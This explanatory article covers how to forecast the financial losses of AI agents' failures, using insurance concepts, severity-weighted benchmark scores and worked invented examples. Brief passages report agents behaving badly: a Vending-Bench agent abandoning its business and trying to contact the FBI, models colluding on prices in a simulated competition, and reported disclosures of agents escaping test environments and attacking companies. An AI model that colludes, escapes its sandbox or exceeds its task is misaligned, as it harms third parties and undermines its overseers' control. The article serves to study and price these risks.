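# Evaluations that forecast the financial losses caused by AI agents

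## Why a benchmark score does not say what failures will cost

Loss-forecasting evaluations estimate how much money an AI agent's failures are likely to cost over some period, usually a year, and how much more a very bad year could cost than an ordinary one. They take their vocabulary from insurance. Most published tests of agents instead measure the share of tasks that the agent completes. That figure is useful to anyone building or choosing a system, but an agent that fails less often can still cause larger losses, because some failures cost much more than others.

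### Agents, traces and benchmarks

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or issuing refunds. A chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not an agent. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for insurers between information risk, where a system gives a bad answer or recommendation, and action risk, where a system carries out a decision that directly causes a loss. Zhu treats this as a scale that ranges from assistants that draft text, through copilots that prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it, to systems that complete transactions unaided. The same underlying model can be used anywhere on the scale, and its position affects both the number and the size of the insurance claims it produces.

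A chatbot's wrong answer can also cost money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. But a customer had to read that answer and act on it, whereas an agent can act without that step.

A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent did during one task. For a refund, it might contain the customer's message, the order lookup, the amount the agent entered in the payment system and the email that closed the case. Estimating the cost of failures requires the trace because the end state may not show an expensive mistake. For example, the right customer may have the refund and the ticket may be closed, even though the agent first sent the same sum to somebody else.

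A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare systems and track progress. SWE-bench, for example, tests coding, and τ-bench tests customer service. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents, accepts that benchmarks are essential for measuring capability. But it argues that a pass or fail result leaves out the value of the assets the agent can reach, whether anyone could claim for the loss, how much intervening would have cost, and how large the worst losses get. Trout and colleagues likewise find benchmarks useful for triage and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a specific deployment.

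### Two agents, two scores, two costs

Suppose a company expects a customer support agent to handle 200,000 tasks a year (all figures here are invented). It tries two agents on the same 3,000 test tasks. Agent A makes minor errors on 60 tasks, which cost $40 each, and serious errors on 3 others, which cost $5,000 each. Agent B makes minor errors on 120 tasks and no serious ones. A scores 97.9% and B scores 96%, so A ranks clearly higher on a leaderboard, with about half as many errors.

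Estimating the cost of those errors requires three quantities. Frequency is how often a kind of failure happens per unit of use. A's serious errors happen in 3 of 3,000 tasks, or one in a thousand. Severity is how much one failure costs, here either $40 or $5,000. Exposure is how much use there is that could go wrong, here 200,000 tasks a year, together with the assets that the agent can affect. An agent that can refund at most $50 has less exposure than one that can also edit the customer database, even if both handle the same number of tasks. Multiplying the three quantities gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. For A's serious errors, that is 0.001 × $5,000 × 200,000, or $1 million a year.

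| | Frequency | Errors a year | Severity | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, minor errors | 2% | 4,000 | $40 | $160,000 |
| A, serious errors | 0.1% | 200 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A, all errors | 2.1% | 4,200 | | $1,160,000 |
| B, minor errors | 4% | 8,000 | $40 | $320,000 |

Agent A has the better score but more than three and a half times the expected loss of the other agent, and most of that loss comes from three of the 3,000 test tasks. If a serious error cost less than $800, A would also have the lower expected loss. The score can't be used to tell whether a serious error costs more or less than that, because it counts a $40 error and a $5,000 error as one failure each.

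A's extra accuracy has some value, since A gets 3,800 more tasks a year right than B. But to make up for the additional $840,000 of losses, each of those tasks would have to bring the company about $221 on top of the avoided error cost, which is a lot for a support ticket.

Three serious errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and B's clean record does not prove that B never makes one. If B's true rate were one serious error in 3,000 tasks, a test of this length would still show none more than a third of the time. At that rate, B's expected loss would be about $650,000 a year, and B would still be the cheaper agent, but by a smaller margin.

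*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does a similar multiplication for a real model. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviour. The paper multiplies that rate by rough figures for how common such requests are, how rarely a failure leads to legal liability, how large the platform is and how much a case costs. The result is about $10,000 a year. Every factor is an order-of-magnitude guess, so the total is unreliable. The benchmark supplies only one of the five factors. A platform with a hundred times the traffic would have the same 0.6% failure rate but, on the same assumptions, an expected loss of about $1 million a year.

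### Ordinary years and very bad ones

Expected loss is only an average, whereas a loss distribution gives the range of possible total losses in a period and the probability of each. Suppose a second invented company loses $100,000 a year in nineteen years out of twenty and $4.5 million in the other. Its expected loss is $320,000 a year, the same as for agent B. But if B's small errors arise independently, the company using B will lose close to $320,000 every year, because chance changes the total from some 8,000 errors by only a few thousand dollars. The second company will lose less than that in nearly every year, but the $4.5 million loss may bankrupt it.

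Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, and CVaR at 95% averages the worst 5%. For the second company, the worst 5% is the one year in twenty, so its CVaR at 95% is $4.5 million. For the company using B, it is about $327,000. This gap matters to insurers because, as Trout and colleagues explain, when two risks have the same expected loss, insurers must hold a much larger capital buffer for the more variable one, which raises the price of cover.

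Unusually bad years often come from correlated losses, which hit many users at once from one cause, such as a fault in a shared model. Losses can also be correlated within one firm. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. With agents, the shared part is usually the underlying model, and according to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. An average over test tasks run separately cannot show how many failures would happen together.

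Some evidence suggests that typical losses are falling while extreme losses are rising. Trout and colleagues report an index of public AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events. Over a similar period, the most serious cases went from the Air Canada refund to wrongful-death suits. Many of these cases involve chatbots rather than agents, so they are only a rough guide. A rising success rate would be consistent with the fall in typical losses, but it would not show that extreme losses were growing.

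### Benchmarks that count money

Some benchmarks report results in dollars, but they measure earnings rather than losses. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), OpenAI's SWE-Lancer uses over 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million, and a model's earnings are the value of the jobs it completes. The paper also offers a similar set of more than 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. A failed job adds nothing to these earnings, whether the faulty code would have been harmless or would have wiped the client's records.

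The task in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is closer to running a business. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee, and scored it on its final net worth, which counted cash in hand, cash in the machine and unsold stock at wholesale prices. They ran every model five times and reported the worst run alongside the average. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader at the time, averaged $2,218, with a worst result of $476. Failures recorded in the traces account for part of the spread. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

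Later versions still emphasize profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the successor's single headline score as the money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, so the headline no longer shows the worst run. *AutoVend* (2026) moves the task to a network of machines where every restocking visit costs money, and finds that four of five agents do worse than a simple rule-based inventory control method.

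Earnings don't show how likely losses of different sizes are, because gains and losses cancel in the total, and five runs are too few to estimate the probability of a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks. The simulated business can also lose little more than the money inside the simulation, while a real agent can damage customers, data and third parties worth far more than the sums it handles. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August simulation in which three models running rival machines emailed one another and began to coordinate prices. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Price-fixing can bring fines and lawsuits outside a simulation, but in the benchmark any profit from it just adds to the balance.

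### Why insurers want loss forecasts now

A loss forecast would help a company choose between A and B, but insurers need one more urgently because they already carry the risk. A business policy written before agents existed usually neither includes nor excludes them, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. The industry calls this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies, mainly cyber, directors' and officers', general liability and technology errors-and-omissions cover. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gains if people take silent coverage seriously, since it certifies and insures agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The problem itself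 is less doubtful, since Lyons also describes it and insurers are now rewriting policies to deal with it.

In the United States, the rewriting of policies has mostly meant adding exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part, and CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed operations. The forms' definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. Trout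 and colleagues object that this puts agents in the same class as simple text generators, despite their different risks.

The large insurers Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and reports that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Its report, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, interprets the filings as securing an option that insurers may or may not use at renewal. Some British insurers are instead writing AI explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy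 Updates*. Cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, are also reviewing their wording. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, connect these reviews with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies.

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims, but there are few for AI agents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports figures from the insurer Allianz showing that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data. Allianz says this is because staff file AI losses under cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking them. That is plausible, but the figures would also fit if AI losses have been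 modest so far. Without better labels, nobody can tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

Better labels would only partly solve the problem, because claims history goes out of date. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, two-year-old claims describe agents whose longest tasks were about one sixty-fourth as long as today's. Zhu is less worried about missing data, noting that cyber insurance developed using scenario analysis and exposure assessment before it had an extensive claims record. That precedent is only mildly reassuring, since the cyber insurance market took roughly twenty years to mature, according to CSIS.

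Trout and colleagues want insurers to fill the gap by testing the current system. A performance evaluation measures how often the system fails under normal conditions, which gives insurers an estimate of frequency. Red teaming deliberately provokes failures to learn how bad they can get, which helps to bound severity. Specialist insurers already sell explicit AI cover, with limits that CSIS puts at $25–50 million per customer, and they have to set prices before a long claims record exists. A company whose insurer has excluded AI, and which buys no specialist cover, bears any losses itself and has to budget for them.

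## Choosing whose loss to forecast, and over what use

A company that has to budget for its agent's failures needs to decide, before it runs any tests, whose loss to forecast, whether to include all of it or only the part an insurer would pay, which period to cover, and what unit of use to count. These choices can make the same error look cheap or expensive.

### One deleted record, several losses

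Suppose the invented company from the previous section picks agent A, which then deletes a business customer's record by mistake. Staff spend $1,500 worth of time rebuilding it. The customer loses $9,000 of profit on orders it can't fill, and the company pays it $3,500 in compensation. The company's loss is $5,000, the earlier figure for a serious error. Its insurance policy covers both costs, with a $2,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays).

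| Whose loss | Amount | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Company, before insurance | $5,000 | Rebuilding plus compensation |
| Company, after insurance | $2,000 | The deductible |
| Insurer | $3,000 | $5,000 minus the deductible |
| Customer | $5,500 | $9,000 minus compensation |
| Model developer | $0 | Its contract excludes such losses |
| All of them together | $10,500 | Rebuilding plus the customer's lost profit |

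The combined loss is less than the company's $5,000 plus the customer's original $9,000, because compensation only moves money from the company to the customer. Society's loss could be even smaller if a competitor fills the orders, or larger if the error also causes harm that nobody can claim compensation for.

The developer's forecast loss is zero because of its contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, exclude consequential damages, including lost profits and lost data, and cap each side's remaining liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. They also make the customer responsible for deciding when a person should review the model's outputs. The liability limits do not cover Anthropic's promise to defend customers against intellectual-property claims, so a copyright suit may matter more to a developer than a large number of deleted records. The developer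 could still face other losses, since the limits apply only as far as the law allows, and the deploying company's own customers never signed the terms.

Trout and colleagues argue that firms that build agents, firms that deploy them and model providers all need insurance against two kinds of loss. First-party losses are damage to a firm's own systems, data, operations or reputation, while liability losses arise when the firm harms someone else who then sues. Zhu expects that developers are more likely to be sued over defective design or poor model performance, and deployers over inadequate supervision or the decision to use an agent for the job.

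A company choosing between agents should forecast at least its own first-party and liability losses. That forecast would still omit the customer's remaining $5,500 loss, which is more than the company lost. A regulator would want to include it, and so would a company that expects unhappy customers to leave.

### What an insurer would pay, and in which year

Claimable loss is the part of a loss that someone could recover under an insurance contract. The deductible excludes small losses, and a limit caps the payout on large ones. Agent A's 4,000 minor errors a year cost $40 each, so none reaches the deductible, and a forecast for the insurer can ignore 95% of A's errors. The insurer would expect to pay $600,000 a year for A's 200 serious errors and nothing for agent B's errors, even though B's cost the company $320,000.

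*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* reduces the claimable loss when records make it hard to show that the agent caused the damage. A company that improves its logs could therefore increase its claimable loss even if its total loss stays the same.

The contract also has to define what counts as one loss. Suppose a single fault leads A to delete 200 records in an afternoon. An insurer that treats each deletion as a separate loss subtracts 200 deductibles and pays $600,000. If it treats them all as one loss, it subtracts one deductible and pays $998,000, unless a limit applies. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies could specify, for instance, whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

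Forecasts usually cover a year, but which year a loss belongs to can depend on the type of insurance policy. If an agent deletes a record in December and the customer sues in March, the loss falls in the year of the error under an occurrence-based policy and in the year of the claim under a claims-made policy. General liability policies are typically occurrence-based, according to Zhu, while cyber policies are often claims-made for third-party claims. A forecaster who mixes the two can count a loss twice or miss it.

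An agent may also change considerably within a year. Trout and colleagues expect a policyholder's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal, as the company alters its agents and safeguards. They also report anecdotal evidence that usage tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production. Over a shorter period, the system has less time to change, but there are fewer errors to check the forecast against.

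### Why one model has no single loss figure

The unit of exposure is what the forecaster multiplies the failure rate by. For a support agent, the natural unit is the task. Tasks are harder to separate when someone uses a coding assistant all day, so a user-year (one person's use for a year) may be more practical. Counting by product or by model is easiest because it requires only sales records, but the forecaster must then assume that every customer puts about the same amount at risk.

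That assumption is usually wrong. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* describes four invented customer profiles, with average assets within the agent's reach of $2,000 for read-only work, $12,000 for support, $35,000 for coding and $250,000 for financial operations. If an agent destroyed everything it could reach, the same model would cause 125 times as much damage for the financial customer as for the read-only one. The failure rate can vary too. Trout and colleagues note that two systems built on one model can fail in very different ways, depending on their guardrails, prompts and methods of retrieving information.

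*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* therefore proposes the episode as the unit, meaning the combination of one customer, one task and one trace. A short proof shows that moving from one price per product to one price per episode reduces the average squared pricing error by exactly the variance of expected loss among episodes that share a product. For example, if half of a product's tasks have an expected loss of $1 and the other half $9, a single price of $5 is wrong by $4 for every task. If all the tasks had an expected loss of $5, pricing each episode separately would not reduce the error.

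In the paper's simulated portfolio, a single price per product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the episode-based price differed by $569. This gap overstates how useful traces are, because the simulator generated them from the same hidden failure probability that determined the losses. Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 traces from coding agents, the paper's risk score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

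The model remains a useful unit for forecasting correlated losses. To estimate how many customers one faulty update could affect, an insurer needs to count customers by model, though it can't work out from that count what each customer would lose.

### Defined roles and comparable histories

A forecast has to use traces from finished tasks, which help only if future tasks resemble them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* therefore limits its method to agents with a defined role. An agent in such a role does a fixed category of task with bounded permissions, and builds up a history of comparable traces. For example, a support agent that can look up orders, edit customer records and issue refunds up to a set amount has a defined role, unlike an agent with access to every system and a general instruction to help the business.

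The paper's finite-sample theorem compares two pricing rules fitted to the same past episodes. One uses only the product's identity, and the other also uses the customer and the trace. With high probability, the trace-based rule's advantage is at least the true value of the extra information, minus a penalty for estimating from limited data. The penalty grows with the number of features needed to describe a trace and shrinks as episodes accumulate. Ignoring logarithmic terms, guaranteeing an advantage takes twice as many episodes if there are twice as many features, and four times as many if the extra information is half as valuable.

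A defined role limits the number of features in each trace, while an unrestricted agent has no such limit. If the insurer records 10 features at each step and the role allows at most 30 steps, each trace has at most 300 features.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for trace-based pricing to be the better method, but it does not show that general-purpose agents are unpredictable. The paper accepts that software could compress such an agent's traces into a manageable number of features. It objects partly on contractual grounds, because without a role, a claims adjuster could not check why a trace belonged in one risk group and not another, and the customer would not know which activities the policy covered.

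The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A shared fault makes episodes dependent, and a model update can change the distribution, so a company may have to discard part of its history each time the developer releases a new model. The formula contains an unspecified constant, so an insurer can't use it to work out whether 1,000 traces are enough or 1 million are needed.

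### Agents with open-ended work

Many companies want agents because they can't list their tasks in advance. Trout and colleagues describe agents as inherently general-purpose, with extremely open-ended prompts, even when developers try to restrict their actions. People are also giving agents broader tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to other software. Tools that take actions, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The main cause was growth in general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimates use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, but the change is large.

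One response is to limit the agent's permissions without restricting the requests it receives. Customers can send a support agent any message, but if it can refund at most $50 and can't edit the database, each mistaken refund has a known maximum cost. This works less well for an agent that controls a browser logged in to the company's bank, because it has nearly the same permissions as the employee it works for.

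*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* concedes much of the objection. It excludes open-ended exploration, self-improving systems and agents that create new goals, and recommends delaying insurance cover for them until there are narrower roles, explicit caps or public governance of the risk. That leaves out some of the agents whose losses are hardest to budget for. The paper also counts coding as role-bounded work, which seems too lenient if the agent can run any command on a developer's machine.

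### Measuring how much an agent is used

Insurers typically estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call these crude proxies, since a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise internal documents can have the same revenue as one running many AI customer service agents. They would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting API calls (requests that software sends to a model) or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Light users would then no longer subsidise heavy ones. They compare this approach to telematics in commercial car insurance, which automatically collects data on driving.

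Telematics can record how someone drives as well as how far, and the equivalent data for agents would cover more than how much they are used. Model providers could report which tools an agent calls, how often it moves money or runs code, which model version it uses, whether content filters are on, and whether requests for human approval happen as designed. An insurer could use summaries of the agent's outputs to check whether it has stayed within its defined role, for example whether a support agent has begun to give financial advice.

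Usage data gives little information about what each action could damage. Zhu would therefore start with an inventory of exposure that lists the use case, sector, users, transaction volume, degree of autonomy, permissions, connections to physical systems and importance of the decisions. Zhu would base prices mainly on this inventory and on scenarios of what could go wrong, giving particular weight to permissions.

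Call counts are also hard to convert into task counts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so a provider may know that a customer made 4 million calls without knowing whether they were 200,000 tasks or 20,000. The deploying company can usually count its own tasks, but a task count can still understate a rise in exposure. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and estimated from comparisons with freelance job postings that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. If potential losses rose in line with task value, a company with a steady number of tasks would have had about 25% more at risk.

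### How many actions cannot be undone

Permissions matter most when nobody can reverse the result. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its API and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

A 0.8% rate is low for a single call, but a task can involve many calls. If each of the support agent's 200,000 tasks took 20 calls, that rate would mean 32,000 irreversible actions a year. If those actions were spread at random, about 15% of tasks would include at least one. A support agent's true rate could be well above or below 0.8%, since nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where agents make many small file edits. The sample also covers only one provider and may include tests as well as real work.

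Agents have access to far more irreversible actions than Anthropic's figure suggests. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and put 21.5% in the least reversible of five classes. The two findings are compatible, because agents may rarely call those tools. The ratings are drafts, however. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher.

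Their definition also shows why the deleted record is hard to classify. Exact restoration requires a full copy of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup may meet the first condition, but if the customer has already turned away orders, restoring the record will not recover those orders. Even a successful restoration can do damage. In the file and database experiments, returning everything to its earlier state sometimes erased work that other people had added since.

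## Grading errors by how serious they are

The simplest way to make a test score separate a $40 error from a $5,000 one is to weight errors by severity. Evaluators sort the agent's errors into levels, give the more serious levels larger weights, multiply the number of errors at each level by its weight, and add up the results. This takes far less work than a loss forecast because evaluators don't have to estimate what the errors cost. But they still have to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agent looks better.

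### Weights in classification and translation

Machine-learning researchers weighted errors by their cost long before they had agents to test. They used a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to every combination of predicted and true outcomes. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, even if this means acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

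Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number doesn't change which decisions are best, so weights of 1 and 5 lead to the same decisions as costs of $1,000 and $5,000. A company can choose between options using only the ratios, but it needs the dollar amounts to forecast a loss.

One of Elkan's examples shows that weights can lead to the right decisions but give the wrong totals. A widely used dataset of German loan applicants came with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. The 1 is the profit the bank missed, but the matrix doesn't count that profit when the bank makes the loan and is repaid. Suppose a bank has four applicants, one for each outcome in the matrix. It earns 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 down, while a bank with four repaid loans ends up 4 up. The real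 difference is 8, but the matrix gives 6. The matrix still leads to the right lending decisions because it overstates the cost of both options for a good customer by 1. With either the matrix or the corrected costs, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above five in six.

Translation researchers use weights to score text that contains many kinds of errors, mainly under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations. They compared ten systems for each language pair, counting human translators as systems. They gave a minor error a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking against the ability to tell systems apart. A minor punctuation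 error counted 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse counted 25. They left out the "critical" level found in many MQM schemes because its definition often depends on context.

None of these numbers measures how much an error harms a reader, and the choice of numbers can change the ranking when systems have similar scores. In the German results, eTranslation's system finished just ahead of Tencent's, with an average penalty of 2.33 against 2.35, because it made slightly fewer minor errors. Tencent's system did slightly better on major errors, so a heavy enough weight on those would have put it ahead.

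### The Princeton safety metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) applied severity weights to agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose twelve metrics in four groups: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. They use "safety" to mean only that the agent does limited damage when it fails, and they do not test deliberate attacks.

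Their compliance metric is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules. For customer service, the rules include verifying the caller's identity and refunding the correct amount. The harm metric looks only at tasks with at least one violation. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1.0, and the worst violation sets the weight for the whole task. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder violations. Risk is then the probability of a violation times its mean severity:

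risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 of 100 tasks, and the worst violations in those four tasks are rated low, low, medium and high. Compliance is 0.96. The harm score is the average of the four severity weights, 0.5. The risk is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk, or 0.98.

Scoring only the worst violation prevents many trivial errors from outweighing one grave error. It also discards information that a loss forecast needs, since an agent that deletes 200 records in one task gets the same score as an agent that deletes one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) also scores only the worst violation, using a seven-level scale for agents that use tools. *MASIF* (2026), which covers teams of agents, instead adds up all the weighted failures and divides by the number of steps in the trace. The same failure therefore counts half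 as much in a trace twice as long, although it costs the customer just as much.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. It checked each trace against the rules and gave every error a severity from 0 to 10. The researchers then grouped scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, and anything higher as high. The judge's instructions use harsher labels, with 3.5 to 5.5 as medium, 6 to 8 as high, and 8.5 or more as critical. "High severity" in the published results therefore means a more serious error than it does in the instructions. For example, an exposure of personal data that is high under the instructions enters the formula as medium, with half the maximum weight.

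### What the Princeton tests found

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

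On τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Princeton's *Key Findings* page adds that high-severity violations persist, and that safety scores improved for almost all agents when the researchers removed faulty tasks. Errors in a benchmark may therefore make agents look more dangerous than they are.

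Violations were much rarer on GAIA. In Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* table, one agent has a safety score of 1.00 and a harm score of 0.33. Its violations had an average weight of 0.67, between medium and high, but they were too rare to affect the rounded safety score. The harm scores are based on very few cases, because GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 runs, and compliance that rounds to 1.00 leaves at most four runs with a violation. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of safety on this benchmark, since an agent that solved 28.1% of the tasks and one that solved 74.7% both had safety scores of 1.00.

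A combined score is hard to interpret even when violations are common. In Princeton's results, OpenAI's o1 has a safety score of 1.00 on GAIA, but 0.93 and 0.89 on two other sets of tasks. Since each task with a violation has a weight between 0.25 and 1, a score of 0.89 could mean high-severity violations in 11% of tasks or low-severity violations in 44%.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score, but leave safety out. They argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions. Its average over all four would be 0.85 if it were perfectly safe, and 0.8475 if it caused catastrophic harm in one task out of a hundred. The researchers would rather treat safety as a hard constraint,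 so that an agent can't make up for any decline in safety by being more consistent.

This is a good reason to report safety separately, but the safety score has the same problem. Catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks and low-severity violations in 4% of tasks both give a score of 0.99. A company that wants a hard constraint would do better to limit the number of high-severity violations.

### Why the graded score picks the costlier agent

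The two invented support agents were each tested on 3,000 tasks. Agent A made 60 minor errors and 3 serious ones, while agent B made 120 minor errors. If minor errors count as low severity and serious ones as high, the Princeton weights give A a total of 60 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.0 = 18 and B a total of 120 × 0.25 = 30. Dividing by 3,000 gives a risk of 0.006 for A and 0.01 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
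|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Harm score | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Risk | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Expected yearly loss | $1,160,000 | $320,000 |

The graded score ranks B as worse, although A causes larger losses. The harm score alone shows that A's errors are more serious, but A's lower error rate outweighs this when the two are combined.

The ranking reverses because the weights treat a serious error as four times as bad as a minor one, but it costs 125 times as much. B makes 60 more minor errors than A, and A makes 3 serious ones, so the ranking changes when a serious error is weighted as 20 minor ones. At $40 per minor error, this matches the $800 threshold at which the two agents' expected losses are equal.

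Other published scales use weights both above and below 20. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. The MQM guide *Preliminary Stage* gives minor, major and severe translation errors default weights of 1, 5 and 25. The European Parliament multiplies minor, major and critical translation errors by 50, 150 and 1,500. The table applies the top ordinary weight on each scale to A's serious errors and expresses each agent's penalty as the equivalent number of minor errors.

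| Scale | One serious error equals | A's penalty | B's penalty | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, high | 4 minor errors | 72 | 120 | B |
| Freitag and colleagues, major | 5 | 75 | 120 | B |
| *First, do NOHARM*, severe | 24 | 132 | 120 | A |
| *Preliminary Stage*, severe | 25 | 135 | 120 | A |
| European Parliament, critical | 30 | 150 | 120 | A |
| Invented dollar costs | 125 | 435 | 120 | A |

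The medical and translation scales weren't designed for support agents, so a company shouldn't adopt one just because it gives the right order here. The grader's choice of label matters as much as the choice of scale. If a grader using the European Parliament's scale called a deleted record major instead of critical, the deletion would count as only three minor errors, and B would look worse again.

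Severity levels are ordinal, meaning that a high-severity error is worse than a medium one but the levels don't measure how much worse. Multiplying and averaging the weights treats them as amounts anyway. The top level also has no upper limit on cost, so if each of A's serious errors cost $5 million, A's risk score would still be 0.6%. Companies also can't assume that their levels match, since Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, still list standard severity classes for AI failures as work to be done.

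### Testing a ranking under other weights

Some rankings of agents don't depend on the exact weights, as long as the weights rise with severity. One agent can't have a higher penalty than another if it has no more errors in total, no more errors of medium or high severity, and no more high-severity errors. This is because the penalty is the sum of three terms, each of which grows with one of these counts: total errors times the low weight, medium and high errors times the difference between the low and medium weights, and high errors times the difference between the medium and high weights.

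Agents A and B fail this test. A makes fewer errors in total (63 against 120) but more serious ones (3 against 0), so their order depends on the weights. The next step is to find the cost ratio at which the order flips and ask whether the true ratio is likely to be higher or lower. The order flips at a ratio of 20, and the estimated ratio is 125, so B would be the costlier agent only if the estimate were more than six times too high. A company can often judge this with only a rough idea of its costs.

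The ranking may also depend on which tasks were in the test. Freitag and colleagues examined this by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of results at random from the original ones and recalculating the ranking. If A and B were resampled this way, with 3,000 results drawn each time, B would look worse in almost every sample when a serious error counts as 4 minor ones. When it counts as 24, A would look worse in about 58% of samples. When it counts as 125, A would look worse in about 95%, and the rest would be samples that include none of its three serious errors.

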